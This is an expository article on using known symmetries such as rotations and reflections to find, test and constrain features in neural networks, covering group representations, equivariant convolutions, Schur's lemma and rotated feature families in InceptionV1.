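# Using known symmetries to find and check features inside neural networks

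## Symmetry, equivariance and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron. It computes them by multiplying the previous layer's activations by weights learned in training and applying a simple function to each result. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They might propose that one neuron in an image network responds to curves, or that a combination of neurons in a language model responds to French text.

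A symmetry is a transformation that changes an input while preserving what matters about it. For example, a photograph turned on its side shows the same objects. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, have one symmetry built in. They apply the same small filters at every position, so shifting the image shifts the activations by the same amount, although some steps that shrink the image make this slightly inexact. Interpretability researchers can also use symmetries to check their claims about a network, because they know the symmetries in advance.

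### Why claims about neurons are hard to check

The usual way to describe a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and name what they have in common. This description can rarely be checked against a correct answer, because interpretability lacks true concept labels (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that a description drawn from top examples can reflect regularities in those examples even when the direction being described is random. Scoring the descriptions is of limited help, because many commonly used scores stay the same after massive changes to the concept labels, according to Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

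"This neuron detects X" can mean several things, which Shi and colleagues grade by strength. The weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about X. Stronger claims are that a stated type of decoder can read X accurately, that a method has recovered the right direction for X, that a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing the network's behaviour, and that intervening on X changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The strongest is that the account predicts results it was not fitted to. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) similarly argues that interpretability claims should work as scientific hypotheses and generate predictions.

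Researchers can easily derive predictions from a known symmetry. Joshi and colleagues compare someone interpreting a network to someone holding two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, but can be told apart with a magnet. Rotating an input is a similar interaction, because the researcher knows exactly what has changed and what has not.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) applies the idea to explanations of single predictions. Suppose a network's reading of a heart trace does not depend on where in the heartbeat the recording starts. If the starting point shifts, a map of which parts of the trace mattered should shift with it, and a list of the most influential training examples should stay the same. Researchers can run this test without knowing the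 correct explanation. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that named the same training examples for every input would also pass. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that symmetries should define interpretability itself, because they lead to testable conditions.

### An arrow and four quarter-turns

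A small square image of an arrow can be rotated in four ways that leave its square outline unchanged: no turn, a quarter-turn clockwise, a half-turn and a three-quarter-turn. These rotations form a symmetry group called C4. A group is a set of transformations that meets four conditions. Composing any two members gives another member, as two quarter-turns make a half-turn; one member changes nothing; every member has an inverse in the set; and in a chain of three, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) illustrates the same conditions with a regular triangle, which has six symmetries (three rotations and three reflections). Groups can also be infinite, such as the group of rotations by any angle.

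Quarter-turns are convenient because they map a grid of pixels exactly onto itself. A 30-degree turn moves pixels off the grid, so software has to estimate values between the grid points. Sampling an image or a layer's activations too coarsely also causes aliasing, where patterns appear that were not in the original.

A group action defines what each transformation does to a particular kind of object. Applying one transformation and then another must give the same result as applying their composition. The orbit of an image is the set of all versions that the group produces from it. Under C4, the arrow's orbit has four members, a plain bar's has two because a half-turn leaves it unchanged, and a plus sign's has one.

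Now suppose that a layer has four neurons, one for each direction in which the arrow can point.

| Image | "Up" neuron | "Right" neuron | "Down" neuron | "Left" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow pointing up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a quarter-turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a half-turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After a three-quarter-turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Turning the image moves every activation one place along the list, with the last one going to the front. This is equivariance, written f(gx) = g f(x), where f is the function from images to activations, x is an image and g is a member of the group. The same group acts on images and activations in different ways, so g rotates a picture on the left side of the equation and reorders four numbers on the right.

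A fifth neuron that sums the other four responds to an arrow in any direction. Turning the image leaves its output unchanged, so f(gx) = f(x). This is called invariance, and it is the special case of equivariance in which the group's action on the output does nothing, so g f(x) = f(x). The desired behaviour depends on the output. In an example from Crabbé and van der Schaar, the probability that an image contains a cat should stay the same when the cat moves one pixel to the right, while an outline of the cat should move with it.

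Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately unless the symmetry is built in. Many learn it from data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. An equivariance error measures how far a network or layer is from exact equivariance. For mirror images, *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) divides the distance between the outputs for an image and its reflection by the average size of the two outputs. This error is zero for a perfectly invariant network.

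### Group representations and hidden actions

Activations are lists of numbers, so a matrix is the natural way to write an action on them. A group representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every transformation g so that multiplying matrices matches composing transformations: ρ(g₂g₁) = ρ(g₂)ρ(g₁). (Machine-learning papers often use "representations" in an unrelated sense, to mean a layer's activations.) For the arrow detector, the matrix of a quarter-turn sends the activations (u, r, d, l) to (l, u, r, d). Its fourth power is the identity matrix, just as four quarter-turns return the image to its original position. A group representation that permutes coordinates in this way, with one coordinate per group element, is called the regular representation.

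A change of coordinates splits the regular representation into smaller pieces. The sum u + r + d + l does not change under a quarter-turn. The alternating sum u − r + d − l changes sign. The pair (u − d, r − l), treated as a point in the plane, rotates by 90 degrees. These pieces do not mix with each other, and none splits further if the matrices contain only real numbers. Mathematicians call such pieces irreducible representations.

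The arrow detector shows clearly how the symmetry acts on the activations. In a trained network, researchers usually know how a symmetry acts on the input and what it should do to the output, but they don't know the hidden action, which is how a middle layer's activations change when the input is transformed.

A hidden action may permute neurons, as in the table, so that each neuron has identifiable twins, or it may mix them. For example, a layer might store the arrow's direction in two neurons, p for how far it points right and q for how far it points up. An eighth of a turn clockwise sends (p, q) to about (0.71p + 0.71q, −0.71p + 0.71q), so each new activation depends on both old ones. Neither neuron has a twin turned by an eighth, and someone searching for such twins would wrongly conclude that the layer did not respond to eighth-turns in any regular way. A quarter-turn has a simpler effect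 on the same layer. It sends (p, q) to (q, −p), which swaps the two values and changes the sign of one.

The activation function limits how a symmetry can act on a layer's neurons. ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers alone, one neuron at a time. Bökman and Kahl prove that an invertible linear action before ReLU can correspond to a linear action after it only if it permutes the neurons, possibly with a positive rescaling of each. The two-neuron code illustrates why, since ReLU turns both a left arrow, (−1, 0), and a down arrow, (0, −1), into (0, 0). To distinguish them, the layer needs separate neurons for p, −p, q and −q, as in the four-neuron arrow detector.

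Where no function acts neuron by neuron, ρ(g) can still mix neurons. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) therefore allows ρ(g) to be any matrix that approximately predicts the transformed activations from the original ones. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with an equivariant output must have a hidden action in every layer, under conditions on how far the network's function determines its weights.

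### Features, superposition, autoencoders and probes

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, by a single neuron or a direction in activation space (the space with one axis per neuron). Typical examples for a language model are "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". The standard hypothesis is that a layer's activations are roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Joshi and colleagues instead call any subspace of the activations a feature, and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. A feature family is a set of features that are transformed copies of one another, like the four arrow neurons.

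Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer looks the same as when none is active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at a time. A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. Two features at right angles, but tilted by 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, will both show up in both neurons without any overlap between them.

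A sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers such directions without naming them beforehand. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many dictionary entries are active at once. Researchers call the coefficients latents and hope that each corresponds to a feature of the network, but the training does not guarantee this. Joshi and colleagues note that finding a sparse basis that reconstructs the data well does not establish that the basis is unique.

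A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, trained on labelled examples to predict a property the researcher has already named. Its inputs are activations or an SAE's latents. A successful probe shows that a decoder of that type can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. Failure is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss a feature in superposition that a nonlinear decoder would read accurately.

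### Symmetries of the data and symmetries of the weights

The symmetries discussed so far belong to the data and the task. They transform the input without changing the weights, and they hold only for some inputs. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a half-turn, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. Neural networks also have a different kind of symmetry, whose transformations act on the weights instead of the input.

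The simplest symmetry is renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Let W₁ be the weights into the layer, W₂ the weights out of it and P a permutation matrix. As *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) sets out, replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ, and permuting the layer's biases (the constants it adds) in the same way, changes no output. This is because the layer applies the same function to each neuron, so permuting the neurons before or after that step gives the same result. Zhao and colleagues catalogue many other symmetries. With ReLU, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

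Such symmetries follow from the architecture and hold for every input and every setting of the weights, so they give no information about what the network has learned. They mainly make interpretation harder, because a neuron's index is arbitrary and the members of a feature family may be scattered anywhere in a layer.

The two sorts are easy to confuse because both can appear as a permutation of neurons. In an equivariant layer with a permuting hidden action, W₁ρ(g) = P(g)W₁, where ρ(g) now transforms the input. This means that rotating all the layer's filters gives the same filters in a different order. Training may or may not produce weights with this property, whereas the neurons in any network can be renumbered.

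### Finding, verifying and constraining

Symmetry can suggest where to look for missing features. If a layer has neurons for arrows pointing up, right and down, C4 predicts a fourth for arrows pointing left. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observe in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that some natural families have "holes" where a transformed neuron is missing. The missing feature may exist as a direction spread over several neurons, which is how *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) approaches gaps among curve detectors. The network may also simply lack the feature, perhaps because it was seldom useful on the training data. For example, an upside-down dog detector would seldom be useful because photographs contain far more upright dogs than upside-down ones.

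Symmetry can also be used to test a proposed family of neurons. Olah and colleagues describe rotating stimuli that make one neuron fire and checking whether the other neurons fire as expected. This is a specific prediction that can fail, but passing does not show that the neurons represent a meaningful feature. If a layer is exactly equivariant and its hidden action is a permutation, then every direction v in it, even a random one, has a transformed copy ρ(g)v that responds to the rotated input exactly as v responded to the original. The test can therefore confirm that four neurons are rotated copies of one another without identifying what they detect. Supposed arrow neurons would also pass if they were all responding to a dark triangle.

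Symmetry also restricts the weights. Sixteen weights connect four arrow neurons in one layer to four in the next. Under exact equivariance, the weight from neuron a to neuron b must equal the weight between their rotated counterparts, W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), where T(a) is the neuron that responds to the rotated image as a responds to the original. The weight from "up" to "right" therefore equals the weight from "right" to "down", and only four independent weights remain, one for each relative angle. Convolutional networks impose this rule for shifts, and group convolutions extend it to other groups. An invariant neuron that takes input directly from the four arrow neurons must have equal weights from all four. If a proposed mechanism has "up" and "left" exciting such a neuron and the others inhibiting it, either the mechanism is wrong or the network is less symmetric than it appeared.

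## Networks built to respect a symmetry

Designers can build a network that respects a chosen symmetry whatever its weights are. This is the easiest case for interpretability because the designers choose how the symmetry acts on the hidden activations before training starts. These networks therefore show what a researcher can and cannot learn from a symmetry whose action is fully known.

### From shifting a filter to turning it

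An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small filter ψ over an image f. At each position x it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds them up:

(f ⋆ ψ)(x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x)

The resulting grid of responses is called a feature map. The position x also stands for a transformation, "shift the filter by x", and ψ(y − x) is the value of the shifted filter at pixel y. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, replaced the shift with any transformation g from a group:

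(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

Their main example is the group of all combinations of whole-pixel shifts and quarter-turns. The output then has one number for every position and every orientation, so each filter produces four feature maps instead of one. From the second layer on, the input is itself a function on the group, and the filter has to be one too:

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

Here h runs over the whole group. (Strictly speaking this is a correlation, but the literature calls it a group convolution.)

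The proof of equivariance takes a few lines. Write L_u f for the input transformed by u, so that (L_u f)(h) = f(u⁻¹h). Then:

(L_u f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_h f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

= Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh)

= Σ_h f(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h)

= (f ⋆ ψ)(u⁻¹g) = (L_u(f ⋆ ψ))(g)

The second line substitutes uh for h. This only reorders the sum, because multiplying every member of a group by u gives each member exactly once. The third line follows because g⁻¹u is the inverse of u⁻¹g. The argument doesn't depend on the values in ψ, so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

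For the layer to respect the symmetry, all four orientations of a filter must share one bias, and any normalisation must treat them alike. The software makes the rotated copies of each filter, then runs an ordinary convolution with the enlarged set.

### A quarter-turn in numbers

Suppose a 3×3 image has rows 2 1 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 1, and a 2×2 filter has rows 1 1 / −1 −1. The filter responds where the upper part of a patch is brighter than the lower part. It fits in four positions, so each feature map is 2×2. In the top-left position, the response is 2 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 3. The layer also applies three rotated copies of the filter. A clockwise quarter-turn changes the image to 0 0 2 / 0 0 1 / 1 0 0, and the same four filters then give the maps in the last column.

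| Channel (brighter side) | Filter | Map for the original image | Map for the turned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 1 / −1 −1 | 3 1 / 0 −1 | 0 1 / −1 1 |
| Right | −1 1 / −1 1 | −1 −1 / 0 1 | 0 3 / −1 1 |
| Down | −1 −1 / 1 1 | −3 −1 / 0 1 | 0 −1 / 1 −1 |
| Left | 1 −1 / 1 −1 | 1 1 / 0 −1 | 0 −3 / 1 −1 |

The original "up" map is 3 1 / 0 −1. Turning it clockwise gives 0 3 / −1 1, which is the new "right" map. In the same way, "right" becomes "down", "down" becomes "left" and "left" becomes "up". So turning the image turns every map and moves it to the next channel. No channel is equivariant by itself. The new "up" map doesn't contain a 3, so it can't be a turned version of the old one.

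ReLU now sets the negative numbers to zero. At the top left, the activations for (up, right, down, left) are (3, 0, 0, 1). After the turn, the same patch is at the top right, with activations (1, 3, 0, 0).

Suppose each neuron in the next layer adds the value for its own orientation to twice the value for the next orientation clockwise. The "up" neuron computes up + 2 × right, the "right" neuron computes right + 2 × down, and so on. The four outputs are (3, 0, 2, 7) for the original patch and (7, 3, 0, 2) for the turned one, again shifted by one position. Equivariance leaves only four of the sixteen weights free.

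Cohen and Welling point out that if an ordinary convolutional network happens to learn all four rotated copies of a filter without being constrained to, the stack of their feature maps is equivariant to rotation, even though the individual maps are not. InceptionV1, an image classifier that was not designed to respect rotation, comes close to this for some of its features.

"Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks" tested how long a network should keep track of orientation. The data were handwritten digits turned by random angles, with 10,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits, while a network with group convolutions and about the same number of parameters misclassified 2.28%. A third version, which made each feature invariant by taking the maximum over the four orientations after every layer, misclassified 3.21%. Intermediate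 layers evidently do better when they have the relative orientation of parts, which they need, for example, to distinguish a corner from two edges at some other angle. A researcher can therefore expect to find groups of features that differ only in orientation in the middle of such a network, even when its final answer ignores orientation.

### The kernel constraint

Group convolutions need more computation as the group grows. Each filter needs four channels for quarter-turns and would need 360 for one-degree turns. *Steerable CNNs* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) removes this dependence on group size by letting the designer choose any group representation ρ for the activations at each position. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) works out the method for all rotations and reflections of the plane.

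The basic object is a field, which assigns a list of numbers to every position and has a rule for transforming them. A grey-scale image is a scalar field, so rotating it moves the brightness values without changing them. A wind map is a field of arrows, and rotating it both moves and rotates each arrow. In general, a transformation g moves the list at g⁻¹x to x and multiplies it by the matrix ρ(g).

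A convolution between two fields has a matrix k(x) of weights for every offset x from the filter's centre. The condition on these matrices follows from looking at one output position, the origin. For an input f, the output there is Σ_x k(x) f(x). Transforming the input changes this to Σ_x k(x) ρ_in(g) f(g⁻¹x), which is the same sum as Σ_x k(gx) ρ_in(g) f(x). Equivariance requires the result to equal ρ_out(g) Σ_x k(x) f(x) for every possible f. The weights must therefore agree at each offset:

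k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹

The weights at a rotated offset equal the original weights, with the input first rotated back and the output then rotated forward. The software solves this equation once, before training, to get a set of basic filters. Training only sets how much each filter contributes. For a wide range of groups, *Intertwiners between Induced Representations* (2018) shows that every equivariant linear layer is a convolution with a kernel constrained in this way, so the method covers all of them.

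The constraint alone rules out some features. If both fields are scalar, it becomes k(gx) = k(x), and under all rotations each filter must have the same weight at every point on any circle about its centre. Such a filter can detect a spot but not the direction of an edge. A neuron in a network made only of these layers therefore cannot respond more strongly to vertical edges than to edges in other directions, whatever its top images look like. The restriction can also reduce accuracy. In Weiler and Cesa's tests, a network of this sort that respected reflections too misclassified 5.21% of randomly rotated digits, compared with 2.87% for an ordinary convolutional network.

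If the output is a field of arrows, the constraint is looser. The "right" and "up" filters in the table above satisfy it for quarter-turns, with "right" giving each arrow's horizontal part and "up" its vertical part. Two filters are enough here, instead of four, because the "left" and "down" maps are the negatives of the "right" and "up" maps until ReLU sets negative values to zero.

### Schur's lemma and the weights that must be zero

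The group representations used here split into irreducible ones after a change of coordinates. For a layer without spatial extent, the kernel constraint is Wρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g)W, and Schur's lemma then determines most of W. As *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) states it, an equivariant linear map between two irreducible representations is either zero or invertible, and it can be invertible only if the representations are the same up to a change of coordinates.

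If W sends an input v to zero, it also sends ρ_in(g)v to zero, because Wρ_in(g)v = ρ_out(g)Wv = 0. The inputs that W sends to zero therefore form a subspace that the group preserves. An irreducible representation has no such subspace except the zero vector and the whole space, so W sends either only the zero vector or every input to zero. The same argument applied to the outputs shows that a non-zero W can produce every vector in the output space.

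The small layer with outputs (3, 0, 2, 7) shows the lemma at work. It treats the sum, the alternating sum and the pair (up − down, right − left) separately:

- It multiplies the sum by 3, here from 4 to 12.
- It multiplies the alternating sum by −1, from 2 to −2.
- It sends the pair (a, b) to (a + 2b, b − 2a), here from (3, −1) to (1, −7). This lengthens the pair, treated as an arrow, by a factor of √5 and turns it by about 63 degrees.

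All other weights are zero. One number describes each of the first two operations, and two numbers (a stretch and an angle) describe the third, which accounts for the four free weights.

A patch of pixels also decomposes into irreducible representations. Cohen and Welling calculate this decomposition for the eight rotations and reflections of a square, which have five irreducible representations. The nine pixels of a 3×3 patch contain three copies of the type that never changes, one copy each of two types that change sign under a quarter-turn, and two copies of the two-dimensional type. The fifth type, which stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection, does not appear, so no 3×3 filter on a grey-scale image can produce a feature of that type. A neuron that distinguishes a clockwise pattern from an anticlockwise one, in any orientation, must get the information from a larger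 patch or a later layer.

The same decomposition gives the number of free weights. If the input contains mᵢ copies of type i and the output contains mᵢ′ copies, a layer for this group has Σᵢ mᵢmᵢ′ free weights. For example, a filter bank from the 3×3 patch to eight channels, one per symmetry of the square, has 72 weights without the symmetry constraint. With the constraint, the formula gives nine, because the eight filters are rotated and reflected copies of one freely chosen 3×3 filter.

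For continuous rotations, Weiler and Cesa show that the constraint restricts how the weights vary with angle but lets them vary freely with distance from the filter's centre. Each two-dimensional irreducible field has a frequency, the number of times its arrow turns during one full turn of the image. Between fields of frequencies n and m, the weights must vary around a circle as waves with either m − n or m + n cycles. On a pixel grid, a wave with many cycles can look the same as one with few, which is called aliasing, so their software discards waves with many cycles near the filter's centre.

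### Activation functions that keep the symmetry

Linear layers work equally well in any coordinates, but activation functions do not. ReLU preserves the symmetry on a regular representation, where the symmetry only permutes neurons, but not on arrows. For example, ReLU leaves the arrow (3, 4) unchanged, but if the arrow is first rotated a quarter-turn clockwise to (4, −3), ReLU changes it to (4, 0).

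Several other functions do work on arrows. The norm-ReLU subtracts a learned amount from an arrow's length, stopping at zero, and keeps its direction. If the amount is 1, (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2). A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (4, −3), which becomes (3.2, −2.4), the first result after the same turn. A gated function multiplies the arrow by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from a scalar field. Multiplying two fields together also works, and gives a new field with a known transformation rule.

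Cohen and Welling also use a function that turns each activation a into two, ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a). It suits representations that only permute coordinates and change their signs, as quarter-turns do to the two components of an arrow. The output has twice as many neurons, and the group permutes them without changing signs. A researcher therefore sees arrow components just before this function and rotated copies just after it.

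Weiler and Cesa compared 57 combinations of group, field type and activation function on handwritten digits. On randomly rotated digits, a network with regular fields for 16 rotations had an error of 0.82%. Networks with irreducible fields for continuous rotation had errors of about 1.4% for typical versions with the norm-ReLU and 1.01% for the best gated version. Regular fields, the format with identifiable neurons, were therefore also more accurate in these tests, although they used many more channels per field.

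### What a researcher can read off before training

In a network with regular fields, every family of rotated features is complete by construction and its members occupy known places, whereas in an ordinary network the copies might be anywhere in the layer, or missing. Describing one neuron in a regular field therefore also describes its three rotated copies, and tracing the weights behind one traces the weights behind all four.

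The design fixes only the angles between the slots in a family. Training determines what the family detects and which member points up, so the slot that the designer labelled "up" may hold a detector for left-facing edges. The number of distinct features also depends on what is learned. If the learned filter is a round spot, its four copies are identical, and someone counting neurons would count the same feature four times.

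In an irreducible field, a neuron that holds the horizontal part of an arrow does not represent a feature, because rotating the photograph moves its value into the neighbouring neuron. Rotation does not change the arrow's length or the angle between two arrows of the same frequency. The images that most activate one coordinate would share an orientation, but that orientation would depend as much on the choice of axes as on the network.

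If the group contains only rotations, a designer could turn all the arrows in one field by a fixed 30 degrees and turn the next layer's weights to match, and a network with norm-ReLU would still compute exactly the same function. The angle between two fields in a single image therefore depends partly on this arbitrary choice, but a change in that angle from one image to the next does not.

A field type also specifies only what a network may use. In *Deconstructing Equivariant Representations in Molecular Systems*, Lee et al. (2024) found that networks trained to predict a scalar property of molecules did not use many of their irreducible representations, namely those for vectors and more complex directional quantities. This did not necessarily show in the test scores, and removing some of the unused parts improved performance.

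Designers can also drop a symmetry partway through a network. Small edges in photographs occur in every orientation and in mirror image, but whole objects mostly stand upright. When Weiler and Cesa imposed 16 rotations and their reflections throughout a network, its error on randomly rotated digits was 1.65%, because it could not distinguish a digit from its mirror image. Dropping the reflections after the third layer reduced the error to 0.77%. In such a network, the design guarantees each feature a mirrored twin only up to a known layer, so any mirrored pair found later was learned.

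### Whether the symmetry survives training

The proof of equivariance covers every setting of the weights that the design allows. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, measured equivariance after a full training run in networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. The networks are designed to respect rotations in two or three dimensions. Rotating the scene before predicting gave the same result as predicting first and then rotating the prediction, to within about one part in a million, which is roughly the rounding error of the software.

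Wang also discusses Lau and Su's warning that some optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), including the widely used Adam, take no account of a problem's geometry. Such an optimiser can make the weights drift out of the permitted set if they are able to leave it. The warning does not affect these networks, because training adjusts only the amount of each permitted filter, and every choice of amounts is equivariant. In *Approaching the optimal closure*, Agdestein and Sanderse (2026) constructed weights that are exactly equivariant in the computer's arithmetic. Their networks model turbulence and respect the 48 rotations and reflections of a cube. They needed 25 times fewer parameters than an unconstrained network to reach the same accuracy, but did not exceed it.

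Wang trained networks on a limited range of orientations and then divided their error on unseen orientations by their error on seen ones. For the equivariant networks, the ratio was 1.00. For larger unconstrained networks trained on the same data, the median was 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three. Training the unconstrained networks on rotated copies lowered the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. A theorem guarantees the 1.00 for any weights, so Wang treats it as a check for programming mistakes. Rotating the input of an equivariant network and checking that the predicted neurons respond also tests only the code. The theorem doesn't guarantee good predictions. In the three-dimensional task, the error was about 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

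The optimiser still affects which equivariant solution a network reaches, so two networks with the same symmetry guarantees can contain different features. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its path depends on the coordinates in which the weights are written. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) examines this dependence. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. On three-dimensional object recognition, Muon was more accurate with every architecture tested, and it spread the learned weights and activations over more dimensions.

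Some designers deliberately choose not to enforce the symmetry exactly. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) describes methods that relax the constraint during training or only encourage equivariance through the training objective. The resulting networks need the same checks as an ordinary network, even if their architecture appears equivariant.

### One object, many activation vectors

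Common methods of analysis can mislead even when a network is exactly equivariant. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024) point out in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* that an equivariant layer gives an object an orbit of activation vectors rather than a single one. Which vector a researcher sees depends on how the data happened to be collected.

With the four orientation channels, the patch with activations (3, 0, 0, 1) and its turned copy, (1, 3, 0, 0), are about 3.7 apart in activation space. A different patch with activations (3, 0, 1, 1) is only 1 away from the first. A clustering algorithm would therefore group the two different patches and separate the two copies. The appropriate distance is the smallest one obtained by transforming either vector, which is 0 for the copies and 1 for the different patches.

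Hansen and colleagues therefore pass the activations through an invariant function before analysing them. They first tested this on a network that compresses descriptions of small molecules into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the molecules from it. The data set, QM9, has about 130,000 molecules, each with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms. A molecule's atoms have no natural order, so the relevant group consists of all reorderings, and reordering the atoms reorders the list. In this case, sorting the list from smallest to largest removes the ambiguity completely and loses only the arbitrary order. The ordinary distance between two sorted lists equals the smallest distance between any reorderings of them.

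The researchers shuffled the atoms at random and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The raw activations showed no apparent relation to the molecules' chemical properties, but the sorted activations, from the same network and the same molecules, showed clear patterns. When the researchers predicted a molecule's properties from its nearest neighbours in activation space, sorted activations gave consistently lower errors than raw activations or common summaries such as averages. They also decoded points along a straight line between the codes of two molecules. The molecules changed erratically with raw codes and much more smoothly with sorted codes, a difference that held over 10,000 such lines.

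For rotated handwritten digits, there is no equally neat way of sorting, so Hansen and colleagues used randomly chosen linear functions that rotation leaves unchanged. The digit classes, barely visible in a plot of the raw activations, became easy to see, and a nearest-neighbour classifier became more accurate.

Factoring out a transformation can remove too much information. For example, a function that maps every input to zero is invariant. By Schur's lemma, the only invariant linear function of four orientation channels at one position is a multiple of their sum. This sum is the same for (1, 1, 0, 0), two edges at a right angle, and (1, 0, 1, 0), two edges facing opposite ways. To find out whether the network distinguishes corners from stripes, a researcher would need to keep the orientations or use a nonlinear invariant such as the distance above. Orientation can be ignored when grouping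 similar inputs, but it is part of the mechanism by which one layer builds on another.

The ambiguity also arises in networks without equivariant architectures. Hansen and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on randomly rotated digits and looked at an intermediate layer. Upright digits formed neat clusters by class, but the clusters lost much of their separation when the same digits were presented at random angles. A researcher who tested only upright images might have concluded that the layer had already sorted the digits by class.

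### Explanations that lose the symmetry

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether methods for explaining a trained network's predictions respect the network's own symmetries. They scored three kinds of explanation: maps of important inputs, lists of influential training examples, and lists of the concepts that a classifier finds in the activations. Both kinds of list should stay the same when the input is transformed. For each input, they applied transformations from the symmetry group, computed a new explanation each time and averaged its similarity to the expected one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The tests covered heart traces, molecules, three-dimensional point clouds, film reviews and images, under shifts, reorderings, rotations and reflections.

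Many explanations failed to respect the symmetry even though the predictions were exactly invariant. Some methods for finding important pixels compare the input with a baseline, a reference image that stands for missing information. An all-black baseline looks the same after any rotation or shift. Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation use random baselines, so their maps depended on the random numbers chosen and changed when they should only have moved.

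For training examples, methods based on the network's error on each example always passed, because an invariant network makes the same error on every version of an input. Methods based on hidden activations passed only at invariant layers. The same was true of concept classifiers, for the reason Hansen and colleagues describe. A probe for "arrow" trained only on upright arrows may use the "up" neuron and ignore the other three in its orbit. It would then fail to classify a turned arrow as an arrow, even though the network has the information to do so.

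Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging an explanation over the whole symmetry group makes it invariant. They also found that, for concept classifiers, averaging over a random subset of the group already helps. Averaging is a reasonable fix for any explanation that should be invariant.

Most troublingly, they found that a network's predictions can stay almost invariant while its gradients lose their equivariance. Many explanation methods use these gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. This happened during the training of an image classifier whose design favours invariance under rotations and reflections but lets training depart from it. Ordinary networks trained on shifted copies of the data behaved similarly. Their predictions were almost invariant, but their maps of important inputs were clearly not equivariant.

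If f(gx) = f(x) holds exactly and g only rearranges pixels, differentiating both sides shows that the gradient must be rearranged in the same way. But if the two sides differ by a small error, the gradient of that error can still be large. For example, 0.001 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, yet its slope reaches 1. A low equivariance error in a network's output is therefore weak evidence that explanations computed from its gradients are equivariant, so researchers have to measure the two separately. Averaging explanations over rotations is not a safe remedy, because it hides any real difference in how the network treats a rotated image.

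## Rotated and mirrored feature families in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its designers built in only one symmetry, shifts of the image, but Olah and colleagues found that many of its neurons are copies of one another at different angles, sizes or colours. They found at least some such copies in every network they studied that was trained on natural images.

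Group convolutions determine where the copies of each feature are, but in InceptionV1 researchers had to find each family by going through the neurons. They had no mathematical guarantee that any families existed, because nobody required InceptionV1 to give a rotated photograph the same label.

### Copies at other angles, sizes and colours

The best-studied family consists of ten neurons in the fifth layer that respond to curved lines and edges. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the curves have a radius of about 60 pixels and that each neuron responds to a different orientation. At any position in an image, the ten activations form a list. Ideally, turning the image about that position by a tenth of a full turn would move every activation one place along the list, as a quarter-turn does with the four arrow neurons. The match is only approximate because the ten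 orientations are not evenly spaced.

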